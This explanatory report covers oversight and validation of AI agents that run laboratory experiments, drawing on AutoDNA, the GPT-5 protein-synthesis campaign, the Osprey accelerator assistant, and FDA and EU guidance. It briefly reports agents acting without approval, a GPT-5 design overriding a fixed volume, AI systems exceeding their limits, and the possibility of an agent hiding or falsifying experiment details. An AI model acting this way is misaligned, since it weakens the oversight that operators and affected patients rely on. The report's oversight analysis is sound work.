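# Validation, oversight and accountability for AI systems that run experiments in high-stakes settings

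## AI systems that run experiments, and what can go wrong

Autonomous experimentation is laboratory work in which an AI system chooses an experiment, has it carried out, reads the result and chooses the next one. Researchers call a laboratory where robots and instruments work this way a self-driving laboratory. Tobias and Wahab (2025), in *Autonomous ‘self-driving’ laboratories*, date the first published system for optimising a chemical reaction to 1988, when a robotic arm and a light-absorption meter adjusted quantities and reaction times to raise the yield. Such systems usually chose experiments with a narrow optimisation routine. The newest laboratories instead use a language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text that can write prose and computer code. Engineers set the model up as an agent, which is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as software,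 databases or instruments.

Some of these agents are now used in the chemistry behind medicines and diagnostic tests. The people who build, run or depend on them need to know what evidence should exist before such a system is used, who should watch it or approve what it does, and who is accountable if a result is wrong or someone gets hurt. The answers depend largely on what the system does without human help, so it helps to follow one turn of the loop.

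### One turn of the loop

AutoDNA, a laboratory for DNA and RNA work at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, is a useful example because its builders described each step. *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes six agents, each with one job, that pass work to one another in ordinary language. In one series of experiments, the agents looked for a better way to build DNA strands with an enzyme that adds one letter at a time.

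The turn starts with a goal. A user typed a request for a procedure that would match the best published yield and take as little time as possible, with yield the priority. A person is always involved in this step, and the wording matters a lot because it stays fixed in every later step.

A planning agent then drafted candidate procedures with help from an agent that searches the literature, and an inventory agent removed any that needed reagents the laboratory didn't have. In the first round, the system tried two candidates, which used different buffers to wash the DNA. A person can read a plan and reject it at this stage, which wastes the least because the physical work hasn't started.

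A programming agent then turned the plan into machine instructions. It had used the technical documentation to reduce each instrument to a short list of commands, such as "set temperature" and "start" for a thermal cycler (a machine that heats and cools samples). Small mistakes in code are easy to miss. In a separate run, a test for particular genetic sequences, the agent's first draft left out a reagent transfer, so the instruments would have heated and measured empty wells. The agent found the omission when it checked the code against the instrument descriptions. A person or a fixed checking program could also do that review.

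During execution, a scheduling agent ran the code as instruments became free. When three users submitted jobs at once and two needed the same heater, the agents rewrote one procedure to use a thermal cycler instead, without human approval. A person can watch this stage and press a stop button, but by then a mistake may already have spilled, heated or wasted something.

The next steps are measurement and analysis, where a person can require controls (samples whose correct answer the laboratory knows in advance), look at the raw readings, or repeat the work by hand. Wu and colleagues repeated the genetic test by hand and found the same positives among eight samples as in the robotic run.

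Then the agents write the next plan. In the synthesis campaign, the yield per added letter began at 93.0%. The agents proposed causes for the shortfall, changed the buffer, added a detergent, raised the concentrations of a cobalt salt and the enzyme, and reached 98.0%. They then shortened the incubation, the yield fell to 97.8%, and they stopped. Wu and colleagues report that the whole sequence ran without human intervention, but the operator can place an approval gate between any two of these steps, where the system must stop until a named person has approved the next action. Much of the dispute about oversight concerns which steps should have one.

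### Levels of autonomy

Tobias and Wahab set out a five-level scale for laboratories, which researchers adapted from the one that engineers use for self-driving vehicles.

| Level | Name | What the system does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Assisted operation | Machines perform set tasks such as dispensing liquids | Liquid-handling robots |
| 2 | Partial autonomy | Software takes over at least one intellectual step, such as drafting a protocol | Aquarium, a workflow planner |
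| 3 | Conditional autonomy | The system runs at least one full experimental cycle; people step in for anomalies | A mobile robot chemist that ran 688 experiments in eight days |
| 4 | High autonomy | People supply the first hypotheses, goals and plans; the system revises the hypotheses as results arrive | Adam (yeast genes) and Eve (malaria drugs) |
| 5 | Full autonomy | People set a high-level research goal, restock and maintain | "Not yet achieved", as of July 2025 |

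Work on Level 4 systems dates back to at least 2004. According to *Automated Biomedical Research Laboratories*, Adam's builders described its closed loop that year and reported its discoveries about yeast metabolism in 2009, and manual experiments later confirmed its conclusions.

Tobias and Wahab also describe a two-dimensional scale that rates hardware and software separately instead of combining them in a single number. At hardware level 0, people do the experiment by hand. Level 1 automates single tasks, level 2 automates workflows, and level 3 is a fully automated laboratory in which people only restock, reset and maintain the equipment. The software level depends on who defines the search space (the variables and values that the experiments may explore) and who selects the particular experiments to run within it. At software level 0, people do both. At level 1 the computer selects the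 experiments for a single cycle, and at level 2 it does so for many cycles in a row, while people still define the search space. At level 3 the computer also defines the search space.

The two ratings combine into an overall level. Level 4 requires at least a 2 on both scales, and Level 5 requires a 3 on both. A program that plans round after round of experiments while people do all the pipetting is Level 2.

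The search space probably matters more for safety than the number of robots, since it limits what the system can try. Tobias and Wahab also give software more weight, but their reason is that scientific progress depends mostly on the intellectual content of experiments. Companies have their own scales. Ginkgo Bioworks' *What is an autonomous lab?* lists six levels, so a claim to have reached "Level 4" means little unless the reader knows which scale it refers to.

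### What three laboratories have done

In February 2026, OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a Boston biotechnology company, announced that OpenAI's model GPT-5 had cut the cost of making a protein by 40%. Ginkgo supplied a cloud laboratory, an automated laboratory that customers control by submitting instructions remotely. The task was cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins in a mixture of cell extract, DNA and chemicals instead of inside living cells. Smith, Wong and colleagues describe the set-up in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*. GPT-5 designed experiments for plates of 384 small wells. Each plate held four copies of 78 different mixtures, plus controls. Robots filled and incubated the plates, and an instrument measured how much of a fluorescent test protein each well had made. GPT-5 then received the data, wrote a notebook entry on the results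 and designed the next plates.

OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reports more than 36,000 mixtures on 580 plates over six rounds. Smith and colleagues give similar overall totals but count only 29,527 mixtures on 480 plates for the six rounds. The cheapest mixture made the protein at $422 a gram, compared with $698 for the earlier record from Michael Jewett's laboratory at Stanford. Jewett called the work "a pretty big deal" in Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*.

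People did more of the work than the headline suggests. Ginkgo staff wrote every protocol that controlled the machines, and GPT-5 could only fill in recipes within them. Staff also prepared the reagents, loaded and unloaded the machines, and bought reagents that GPT-5 had suggested. When GPT-5's early notebook entries showed wide scatter between identical wells, staff reformulated stock solutions so that the robots could dispense them accurately. After the third round, they switched to a different DNA template and improved the cell extract. The $422 figure comes from follow-up tests that staff ran by hand in 2-millilitre tubes.

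For this reason, the campaign can't show how much of the 40% saving came from the model. Performance jumped in the fourth round, the first with the better template and extract, but GPT-5 also gained web access, data-analysis tools and the preprint from Jewett's laboratory in that round. The campaign also focused on one protein. When the team tried one of the best mixtures on twelve others, six appeared in quantities visible on a standard gel. In WKNO's *Scientists are teaching AI-powered robots to run lab experiments* (2026), Ginkgo's founders stress that people must still supply the right questions and constraints. The paper had not been peer reviewed when that report came out in June.

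The campaign provides a rare count of an agent's design errors. A checking program rejected any plate that broke the rules on volumes, layout, controls or available reagents, and the team asked GPT-5 for twice as many designs as needed because some would fail. Two bad plates out of 480 still got through. In one, GPT-5's design overrode a fixed buffer volume and overfilled the reactions. In the other, its code converted nanolitres to microlitres by dividing by a million instead of a thousand, so nothing but two sugars was added to the wells. Staff discovered both errors after the plates had run. This error rate is low, but it includes only the flaws that somebody noticed. In the first three rounds, a second language model, prompted to act as a senior scientist, also scored the designs, and the best mixtures came from both high-scoring and low-scoring designs.

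AutoDNA, published in *Nature* on 4 November 2026, left people less to do. In its longest demonstration, the system wrote data into DNA, stored the DNA and read the data back without error. The Japanese technology writer 中村 (2026) reports in *AIは、実験室でどこまで働けるか* that this took 11,382 instrument operations. The preprint by Wu and colleagues reported an earlier run in which the system took 162.9 hours and 9,365 steps on 25 instruments to store and retrieve a 46-byte quotation, while people only topped up reagents. People still do the restocking and maintenance, as 中村 notes, and the demonstration covered specific experiments on equipment that people had prepared for them.

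Much less is public about Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Deutscher (2026), in *Anthropic opens AI-powered biology research lab*, relayed a Reuters report of September 2026 that the company had opened a biology laboratory in the San Francisco Bay Area where Claude will direct robots in certain tasks. She infers that it will use the Model Hardware Standard, Anthropic's protocol for connecting AI models to instruments. A spokesperson told Reuters that the laboratory is "not for drug discovery specifically", and outside partners will take on some of the work. Deutscher does not say which tasks staff will do and which they will leave to Claude. The only performance figure she reports is for molecule design. In Anthropic's own pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.1 proposed twelve molecules meant to bind to target proteins, with a hit rate of 50%, compared with the usual 10% to 15%.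 The sample is small, and the test did not measure how well Claude runs a laboratory.

AutoDNA reaches Level 5, at least on the two-dimensional scale, so Tobias and Wahab's "not yet achieved" now needs correcting. The system needs people only for restocking and upkeep, which earns it a 3 for hardware. Wu and colleagues also state that the agents explored and constructed the search space themselves, which earns it a 3 for software. Their preprint came out in the same month as Tobias and Wahab's review. One could quibble that whoever stocks the shelves still limits the search, because the inventory agent discarded any procedure whose reagents were missing.

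Neither AutoDNA nor the GPT-5 campaign reaches Level 5 on the five-level scale, which requires an artificial researcher that takes a high-level goal and works out the rest. AutoDNA's users asked for particular procedures, and Wu and colleagues leave exploratory discovery to future work. The GPT-5 campaign belongs at about Level 4, because people set the list of permitted reagents, although GPT-5 added to it. *Artificial intelligence and automation in enzyme engineering*, a review of July 2026, still treats "lights-out" biology facilities as a long-term vision. These ratings don't measure dependability. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, reviewed the literature up to August 2026 and concluded that self-driving laboratories had established "bounded feasibility". They argue that a controlled experiment of this kind is good evidence about the disclosed apparatus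 but poor evidence about rare hazards or repeated unattended operation.

### Four kinds of harm

The most obvious risk is a physical accident. Both campaigns worked with microlitres of liquid, which limits the harm a robot's mistake can do, and Ginkgo lost one plate to the thousandfold conversion error. Other self-driving laboratories heat solid powders to high temperatures. The same error in a furnace setting, or in the dose of a reactive chemical, could start a fire or injure whoever comes in to restock.

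A false result does its damage more slowly, as others come to rely on it. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* recounts how the A-Lab, a self-driving laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, had to correct a 2023 paper after outside researchers questioned whether its materials were new. In a closed loop, a wrong reading also affects which experiments the system runs next, so one error can shape hundreds of later experiments before anyone outside sees the data. Explanations carry the same risk as measurements, because a reader may build on one without noticing that it is untested. GPT-5 offered several biochemical reasons for what worked, which Smith and colleagues call plausible but in need of further experiments.

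Misuse means deliberately using the system to make something dangerous, such as a toxin or a pathogen. A cloud laboratory removes the need to own equipment, and an agent reduces the need for training. Wu and colleagues present serving non-experts as a central aim, and OpenAI acknowledges that its results "may have implications for biosecurity". Direct evidence of misuse risk is thin in these cases. The strands in AutoDNA's storage demonstration were eight letters long, far too short to be a gene, and GPT-5 was lowering the price of a harmless test protein. The worry is that someone who intends harm could use the same capabilities to make longer strands.

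Last, errors can harm patients or members of the public. In AutoDNA's genetic test, the user's prompt set any fluorescence reading above 3,000 as positive. A badly chosen cut-off or a misfilled tube could lead to a sick person being told they are well. The published system also identified a cancer mutation, according to Freedom Bunker's *China’s New ‘AutoDNA’ AI Lab Needs Humans For Just Two Chores* (2026), which relays *Nature*'s news coverage. Errors could also reach patients through drugs. Smith and colleagues point out that manufacturers already use cell-free synthesis in the commercial production of an antibody-based medicine, so a recipe that an agent altered could in principle reach a patient. *Machine-Learning-Driven Molecular Design and Structure–Property–Performance Relationships in Pharmaceutical Chemistry* lists formulation, degradation and dissolution testing among the jobs that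 future autonomous laboratories should support, and errors there could affect how much drug a tablet releases and how long it keeps.

### What to demand, and of whom

Validation is documented evidence that a system does what it is meant to do in the conditions in which it will be used. The conditions of use are the most important part of that definition. Zhu and Cai argue that an evaluation should cover the whole configuration: the model, the software that supplies its tools and permissions, the environment it acts on, and the person or institution that gave it the task. Changing the commands available to a model can change its results even if the model stays the same. On that view, Ginkgo could have learned little about its plates from a certificate for GPT-5 alone, and another laboratory could learn little about its own plates from Ginkgo's test records.

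Oversight means that people can see what the system is doing, approve or refuse its actions, and stop it. A scientist may read every plan, or a checking program may apply rules that a scientist wrote. Zhu and Cai warn against treating an available takeover button as proof of effective control. The two flawed plates are a small example of this problem, since staff could have halted either one but nobody knew there was a reason to.

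Accountability means that an identifiable person or organisation must explain what happened, put it right and bear the consequences. It depends on an audit trail, which records what the system did, when and on whose authority, and which the system cannot alter. Without one, nobody can say afterwards whether the fault lay in the goal, the plan, the code or a mislabelled bottle.

These demands fall on different parties. The developer builds the AI system and knows how it was trained and tested. The operator (the "deployer" in EU law) is the organisation that runs the system and controls the instruments, stock and staff. The user relies on the output. In the GPT-5 campaign, OpenAI was the developer and Ginkgo the operator, and a company that adopted the new recipe would be a user. Neither OpenAI nor Ginkgo could have validated the arrangement alone, because each held knowledge that the other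 lacked. Day-to-day oversight falls mainly on the operator, while accountability is the demand that each party has most reason to pass to the others. Zhu and Cai add people who are affected by the system but neither gave it a task nor ran it, such as a patient who gets a wrong test result. They say this group needs its own means of notice, complaint and remedy.

People who accept all of this still disagree about what to require, and there are serious arguments for each of four positions. Some would put an approval gate before every experiment, so that a named person must read and approve the plan before anything physical happens. Others would reserve critical uses, where an error can directly harm people, product quality or the integrity of records, for systems that their operators have validated in advance, with every later change recorded, reviewed and re-tested. A third group would let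 the agent work unattended within operating limits, the stated conditions under which it may act on its own, provided that separate controls enforce those limits and the agent cannot change them. A fourth group would require much less in most laboratories, arguing that the typical experiment is cheap, contained and repeatable, and that heavy requirements would delay useful science for little gain in safety.

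## The case for human approval of every experiment

Tobias and Wahab want people who understand an experiment to review and approve every plan, and all the code that will carry it out, before an autonomous laboratory starts work. Those people would then be responsible for the experiment's safety and security, and the software would have to prevent any change to the plan or the code after approval.

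Tobias and Wahab, who make the proposal, are enthusiastic about self-driving laboratories. They think these laboratories could make research considerably safer, because machines don't get tired or distracted. But they don't yet trust AI to be in charge of safety, and they worry that one well-publicised accident could hold back the whole field.

They want the reviewer to consider:

- the hazards of the chemicals and other raw materials
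- how the laboratory will detect and contain a spill or similar accident, and shut down safely
- the sequences of any biological molecules and the identity of any strains
- the handling, mixing and disposal of materials throughout the project

Sequences and strains need attention even when the quantities are tiny, because an organism that escapes can multiply.

Few reviewers could find all this in raw code, so Tobias and Wahab ask developers to add visual symbols and short plain-language summaries. A summary might have exposed the conversion error in the GPT-5 campaign, since "each well receives two sugars and nothing else" is much easier to notice than a wrong divisor. But the software would have to generate that line from the code, because a summary of the agent's intended plan would describe a correct plate and wouldn't show the error.

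### What one approval covers

Because the agent writes a new plan after every round, the operator has to decide how much work a single approval covers.

Under the strictest arrangement, a reviewer approves each step and can check the exact command against the current state of the equipment. But a reviewer of AutoDNA's data-storage run would have had to approve about one step a minute, day and night, for nearly a week. Approving steps one at a time can also hide the purpose of the work. In *Risks of AI scientists*, Tang, Jin and colleagues (2025) warn that a malicious user could ask an agent to make several innocuous components that together cause harm. A reviewer who saw only one component at a time might approve them all.

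Approving a whole plan lets a reviewer see what the experiments are for and requires far fewer decisions. A reviewer who approved the GPT-5 campaign one round at a time would have made six decisions, each covering about 80 plates. That is a lot to read at once, and a reviewer can't foresee a blocked nozzle or a contaminated bottle when approving a plan.

A supervisor who watches the run and can stop it may catch problems of that kind. But the experiment continues unless the supervisor acts, so if the supervisor falls asleep, the robots keep running, whereas an approval gate would leave them idle. Tobias and Wahab want a stop switch as well as prior approval. They say the supervisor should use it on evidence of malicious behaviour, such as an agent hiding or falsifying details of the experiment, and then report the incident to the authorities. They note that this is harder in a cloud laboratory,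 where the people who know the experiment may be far from the equipment.

A looser arrangement requires approval only when the agent departs from the protocol. Le Cong, a Stanford researcher and co-founder of the laboratory AI venture LabOS, told the biotechnology magazine GEN that he recommends instructing the agent that any action not explicitly stated in the protocol needs human approval. This would save reviewers a lot of time, but a prompt can't force the agent to comply, and Cong points out that AI systems sometimes exceed their limits. An approval check in the control software blocks unapproved actions whether or not the agent follows its instructions.

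### Approval on a running accelerator

Osprey, a software framework from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, requires approval of the whole plan and has a separate gate on anything that moves hardware. It runs an assistant in the control room of the Advanced Light Source, a particle accelerator that supplies X-rays and ultraviolet light to more than 40 experimental stations. Mistakes there are serious because any interruption to the beam sets dozens of experiments back by at least half an hour, and sometimes several hours, according to *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Multistage Physics Experiments* (Hellert, Bertwistle and colleagues, 2025).

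Many agents choose each action after seeing the result of the last one, which leaves few natural points for a person to step in before an action does damage. Osprey instead writes a complete plan before it uses any tool (Hellert, Montenegro and Sulc, 2025). The plan lists each step's inputs and outputs, and the operator can approve, edit or reject individual steps.

In the main demonstration, a user asked for a measurement involving magnets whose gaps affect the beam. The system had to find the widest and narrowest gaps each magnet had used in the past three days, then move the magnet through that range and back while measuring the height of the beam. At each of 30 positions, it would wait five seconds for the magnet to settle and then measure five times. The plan broke this into finding the dates, identifying the right control channels, fetching the records, calculating the range, running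 the scan and drawing a graph.

Most of those steps only read or analyse data, but the scan changes the machine. The accelerator's configuration requires an operator's approval before the agent writes to the control system. This extra approval is useful because the plan can't include the actual range of movement, which the agent later works out from the records and writes into the scanning script. The operator has to read the script to know how far the magnets will move.

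Hellert and colleagues report that preparation took a few minutes instead of several hours, even with approval required. The measurement itself took about an hour. This suggests that requiring approval need not cancel out the benefits of automation, but the result comes from a single request, and neither paper reports how often operators rejected or edited a plan.

Osprey is also more permissive than Tobias and Wahab would like. Operators can turn on plan review or change which actions need approval by typing a short command, and a facility could use the same software without requiring any approval. The system can also write a new plan after an error, which a person would have to approve under Tobias and Wahab's rule.

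### Committees that already approve work in advance

Biologists and medical researchers are used to asking permission before they run experiments. An institutional biosafety committee reviews planned work with engineered genes or dangerous organisms. A research ethics committee, which Americans call an institutional review board, does the same for studies on people. Researchers describe their plans to the committee and go back to it if they want to change them.

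*Automated Biomedical Research Laboratories* argues for extending this oversight to automated laboratories rather than creating a new system. In a cloud laboratory, the natural time for review is when a customer submits an experiment. Staff or software could screen the protocol, the reagents and any ordered sequences before anything runs, much as DNA synthesis companies already screen their orders. The laboratory could also check the customer's identity and institution, and allow wider access for low-risk work.

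A plan that changes as results arrive is harder to assess than a fixed one. A committee can't meet every time an agent revises its plan overnight, so it would have to approve a range of possible plans at the start. The review suggests limiting the agent's objectives, reagents and procedures, with human checkpoints before high-risk actions.

Those limits would need to be specific. AutoDNA's agents raised the concentration of a cobalt salt to try to improve the yield. Cobalt salts are toxic, so a committee that approved the chemical by name would also need to set a maximum amount. The committee would also need a rule for which changes require another review. GPT-5 suggested reagents that were not on its original list, which seems like a clear case for one, even if the reagents were harmless.

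Committees would also need members who understand how agents fail. Tang and colleagues propose training institutional review boards in AI safety and having specialised committees carry out standard risk assessments, instead of relying on what researchers choose to disclose. They also suggest that a panel of human experts could approve each request that involves critical tools. They accept that more thorough checks make the system slower. In a chemistry laboratory, delay can itself be dangerous because some mixtures can't safely wait for a panel's reply. Approval would have to come before the physical work starts, or at points where the experiment can safely pause.

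### Work that people should not delegate

Even with a good approval process, Tang and colleagues would for now restrict autonomous agents to well-understood, lower-risk experiments whose safety limits experts have already tested and reviewed. By that standard, GPT-5's work on a harmless test protein would probably qualify, but work on a dangerous pathogen would not. Under their proposal, an agent would start with narrow tasks and take on more as it met safety targets. The restriction could loosen as experts test more kinds of work.

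In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) object to any agent that can write and run its own code beyond limits that people have set in advance. They worry that safeguards cover only what their designers thought of, while such an agent can keep creating new processes outside those safeguards. They also warn that individually safe actions may combine in harmful ways. They accept semi-autonomous systems, in which people keep some control.

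Mitchell and colleagues reached this view by reviewing products, surveys and research, and asking how more autonomy would affect fourteen values, including safety, privacy and accuracy. They found that several risks grow with autonomy and saw no clear benefit in full autonomy. They also cite a false alarm in 1980, when computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America and people found the error by checking other warning systems. The analysis gives a good account of what could go wrong, but it doesn't measure how often, and it wasn't written with laboratories in mind.

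It is also unclear which laboratories the objection would cover. The scale that Mitchell and colleagues use places any model that creates and runs new code at the highest level, which would include AutoDNA's programming agent and Osprey. But their definition refers to code that goes beyond predefined constraints. AutoDNA's code draws on a short list of commands for each instrument, and Osprey's needs permission to interact with the accelerator. It seems fairer to take these constraints into account, in which case the objection would not apply to either system.

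Another reason to keep some work in human hands is to train scientists. Hosseini, Murad and Resnik (2026), in *Benefits and Risks of Using AI Agents in Research*, suggest that scientists might decide not to fully automate certain entry-level jobs, such as experiments to identify which proteins interact. Trainees learn to think critically by doing this work. If agents do all of it, the next generation may lack the skills to check what agents produce. The approval proposal depends on a steady supply of people who can see what is wrong with a plan.

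### Why it has to be a person

All these proposals rest on the belief that agents lack some of the practical knowledge that keeps laboratories safe. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a proposal for safety controls in self-driving laboratories, gives the example of a chemist who recognises the early signs of a reaction running out of control. A biologist may notice contamination, and a materials scientist may realise that a machine is about to fail. Much of this knowledge is tacit, meaning that people use it without having written it down.

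Tang and colleagues offer a plausible reason why agents don't pick up practical laboratory knowledge. Models learn from researchers' abundant writing, but there are few structured records of what researchers do, in what order and with which tools. *Automated Biomedical Research Laboratories* adds that clogs, precipitates or contamination can cause autonomous platforms to fail, while experienced technicians handle these problems routinely.

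This argument is strongest for having a skilled person near the equipment, and a remote laboratory running overnight has no such person. The chemist in the example notices trouble by watching the reaction, and wouldn't see it in a plan. Experience does help with reading plans, since someone who has run a similar procedure may know where it tends to go wrong. *Safe-SDL* concludes from the same examples that engineers should instead build the missing knowledge into the system as enforced limits.

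The other shared claim is that only a person can be answerable. *Autonomous artificial intelligence, scientific research, and human values* sets out three conditions for responsibility: control over the outcome, a moral or legal duty concerning it, and the capacity to be a moral agent. It gives the example of an AI system that studies how much weight a roof can bear but fails to account for heavy snow. The roof collapses and kills 50 people. The system contributed to the deaths, but there would be no point in blaming it. The people who reviewed its work, the developers who designed it and the company that sold it could all be asked to explain themselves. Tobias and Wahab add that the threat of paying damages makes people careful, and that no legal system requires a machine to pay them.

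The condition about control gives the best reason to require approval in advance. Approval gives the person who will take the blame a chance to refuse the experiment. Someone could accept all of the above and still prefer a law that only makes the operator pay for any harm, whether or not anyone had read the plan. Such a law would compensate the victim, but it would not make the experiment safer, because a person who never saw the plan had no real chance to prevent the harm.

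That reply only works if the reviewer can understand the plan. Hosseini and colleagues describe a "responsibility gap", in which the machine can't be held to account and the people nominally in charge lack the training or ability to check its work. They suggest that research teams appoint an "AI guarantor" to take responsibility for the integrity of AI-assisted work. The guarantor would need enough time and expertise to find faults, and the willingness to look for them. Even an expert reviewer could fail to catch faults because of automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

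## The case for validated, unchanging systems in critical work

A person who approves an AI system's work usually sees one plan or result at a time, and some errors only show up across hundreds of them. Sachin Bhandari, a compliance consultant, describes such a case in Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*. A European drug company had built an AI tool that read reports of manufacturing problems and proposed how serious each one was. The quality team approved every classification, and each looked reasonable. A later comparison of the company's sites found that the tool had rated every problem at one of them as low or medium. The model had learned from a site that made sterile products, and this site did packaging. The model gave a low rating to reports without words such as "sterile", and some of those problems should have been rated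 high risk.

Testing the tool on the packaging site's own reports before anyone used it there would have helped, while more careful reviewers probably would not have helped much. This is the argument for using only validated systems in critical work and controlling every later change. Drapeau (2026) explains in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* that test evidence stays useful only if the system in operation is still close enough to the one the operator tested.

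### How manufacturers validate a computer system

Drug manufacturers have worked this way with ordinary software for decades, partly because many tests of a medicine destroy the sample. A company can't open and test every vial, so it has to trust the process that filled them. For example, a company might want a camera system to check the level of liquid in each vial of an injectable drug.

To validate a camera that inspects vials, a manufacturer first writes down the intended use: which vials and filling lines the camera will inspect, in what lighting, and what happens to a vial that fails. It then sets acceptance criteria, such as the largest share of underfilled vials the camera may miss. It does this before testing because people who have already seen a disappointing result can usually think of reasons to accept it.

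The company then tests the system on vials that nobody used during development. This matters more for AI than for older software, because a model can memorise its training examples and do badly on new ones. If staff discard a blurred image or skip part of the test plan, they record the deviation and explain why the result still stands. Once the system is in use, change control requires a recorded decision about whether to test again after any change, such as a new lamp, a different glass supplier or a software update.

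All this produces a file that an outside inspector can check two years later to see what the company promised, what it measured and what has changed since. The inspector would learn much less from a reviewer's signature on an approval form.

### The FDA's seven steps

How much testing a system needs depends on what could go wrong. *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), a draft guidance document from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), proposes a seven-step process for working this out. It is for companies that use AI to produce evidence about the safety, effectiveness or quality of a drug.

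The first step is to state the question that the model will help answer. In the FDA's manufacturing example, which is much like the camera above, the question is whether vials of an injectable drug contain the specified volume. The second step is to define the context of use, which is the model's exact role in answering the question, including any other evidence that people will rely on.

In the third step, the company assesses model risk by combining two ratings. Model influence is how much the model's output counts compared with the other evidence. Decision consequence is how serious the outcome of a wrong decision would be, taking its likelihood into account. The FDA stresses that this risk is not intrinsic to the model, so the same software can be medium risk in one job and high risk in another.

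Suppose the camera system at first only flags suspect batches for inspection. Staff also measure the volume in a representative sample from every batch before they release it. A wrong decision could lead to medication errors, so the consequence is high, but the sample measurements keep the model's influence low. The FDA rates an arrangement like this as medium risk. Now suppose the manufacturer is pleased with the camera, stops measuring samples and releases batches based on the model's output alone.

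| | Model flags batches; staff also measure samples | Model releases batches alone |
|---|---|---|
| Model influence | Low | High |
| Decision consequence | High | High |
| Model risk | Medium | High |

The software and the possible harm are the same in both columns. The FDA doesn't rate the second arrangement, but it rates a comparable clinical example as high in both influence and consequence. In that example, a drug sometimes causes a life-threatening reaction, and a model alone decides which trial participants can go home after a dose instead of staying under observation for 24 hours. In practice, a manufacturer couldn't hand over batch release completely, because existing rules make its quality control unit responsible for the final product.

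The medium rating may be a little generous. Measuring a sample should reveal that a whole batch is underfilled, but it would probably miss one bad vial in ten thousand, so the model is still the only check for that kind of fault.

The fourth step is a plan for showing that the model is credible in its role, and the model's risk determines how much work this takes. For a high-risk model, the FDA may ask about the model's structure and inputs, the source of its training data, how people labelled those data, and how the developers kept the test data separate. Separate data might come from another clinical trial or from different batches. Performance figures need confidence intervals so that a reader can tell 99% on a hundred vials from 99% on a hundred thousand. If a person will work with the model, the company should test the two together. For some low-risk models, the FDA may ask for very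 little.

In steps five and six, the company carries out the plan, ideally after discussing it with the agency, and writes up the results, including any deviations from the plan. In the seventh step, the company and the FDA decide whether the model is adequate for its role. If it isn't, the company can test more rigorously, add training data or safeguards, change the modelling approach, or stop using the model for that role. It can also bring in other evidence so that the decision depends less on the model. The manufacturer in the example could go back to measuring samples.

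The FDA expects some models to adapt by themselves. It asks companies to monitor performance and to repeat parts of the assessment when a change affects performance. Its framework therefore supports testing in advance and controlling changes, but not a rule that critical systems must never learn while in use.

The FDA's framework also leaves out most laboratory research. It excludes drug discovery, and work like the GPT-5 and AutoDNA experiments would usually fall outside it. It does cover the choice of manufacturing conditions, so if a company used GPT-5's recipe to make a medicine and cited the AI system's results to justify the process, the framework would probably apply from then on. The recommendations are not binding, and Drapeau still described the document as a draft in August 2026.

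In January 2026, the FDA and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) published joint principles for good AI practice in drug development. Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues (2026), in *VITAL*, compared these principles with other standards and found broad agreement on matching validation to risk, monitoring systems in use and controlling changes. They also found that none of the guidance set minimum requirements for limiting an agent's autonomy or governing its use of tools.

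### What Europe would require in factories

European regulators have proposed stricter rules for manufacturing. The EU's guidelines on good manufacturing practice (GMP), the standards for making medicines to a consistent quality, already cover computer systems in Annex 11. In July 2025, the European Commission and the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), a network of medicines regulators that extends well beyond the EU, published a companion document on AI, *Annex 22*, for consultation. It applies to models that learn from data and are used for critical work.

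The draft covers only models that are both static and deterministic. A static model doesn't learn while in use, and a deterministic one always gives the same output for the same input. Under the draft, manufacturers should not use adaptive models, probabilistic models, generative AI or large language models for critical work. They may use language models for other work if qualified staff take responsibility for checking that the output is suitable.

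For each of the models that remain, an expert in the manufacturing process has to describe all the inputs the model will receive, including rare ones, and divide them into subgroups such as sites, equipment or types of defect. The test data must include enough examples from every subgroup. Under that rule, the company in Bhandari's story would have needed test reports from the packaging site.

The model must also perform at least as well as the process it replaces, but Drapeau points out that most organisations have never measured the error rate of the people who do the job now. A manufacturer would have to measure how many faulty vials its human inspectors miss before it could set a target for the camera. That is extra work, but it seems worth doing even if the company decides against AI.

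PIC/S is especially strict about keeping the test data independent. People who develop or train the model must never have had access to the test data. The manufacturer has to log every access, keep no copies elsewhere, and record when and how often it used the data. A small company that can't separate its staff may let someone who has seen the test data help train the model, but only alongside a colleague who hasn't. The draft also discourages companies from using generative AI to create test cases. These rules are useful because developers who have seen the test data can tune a model to it without meaning to.

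High accuracy in testing isn't enough either. The system has to record which features of the input led to each decision, for example with a heat map laid over the image, and someone has to check that those features are relevant. A heat map might show that the camera system classifies vials by a reflection on the glass, in which case it could pass every test and then fail when somebody moves the lamp.

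Where appropriate, the system must also log the model's confidence in each answer. If confidence is very low, the manufacturer should consider having the model return "undecided" instead of a guess, so that a person could look at the vial.

After approval, the model, the surrounding system and the whole process come under change control, and a manufacturer that doesn't retest after a change has to justify not retesting. The manufacturer also has to keep checking whether the inputs still resemble those used in testing.

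The draft allows a manufacturer to test a model less thoroughly if a person makes the final decision, but the manufacturer must then monitor that person's training and consistency as it would for any manual job. Depending on the risk, it may also need to have every output reviewed. Bhandari, writing in Pharmaceutical Online, considers monitoring the person harder than testing the model, because most teams have far more practice in testing software than in showing that a person reviews consistently.

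### Why exclude language models?

The draft excludes language models on the grounds that identical inputs might not produce identical outputs. On its own, this reason isn't very convincing. An operator can make a language model close to deterministic by freezing it and switching off the random sampling that varies its answers, but it could then make the same mistake every time. Manufacturers also validate plenty of things that vary. Drapeau gives the example of potency tests that use living cells, for which laboratories measure how much the results vary and set limits on the variation.

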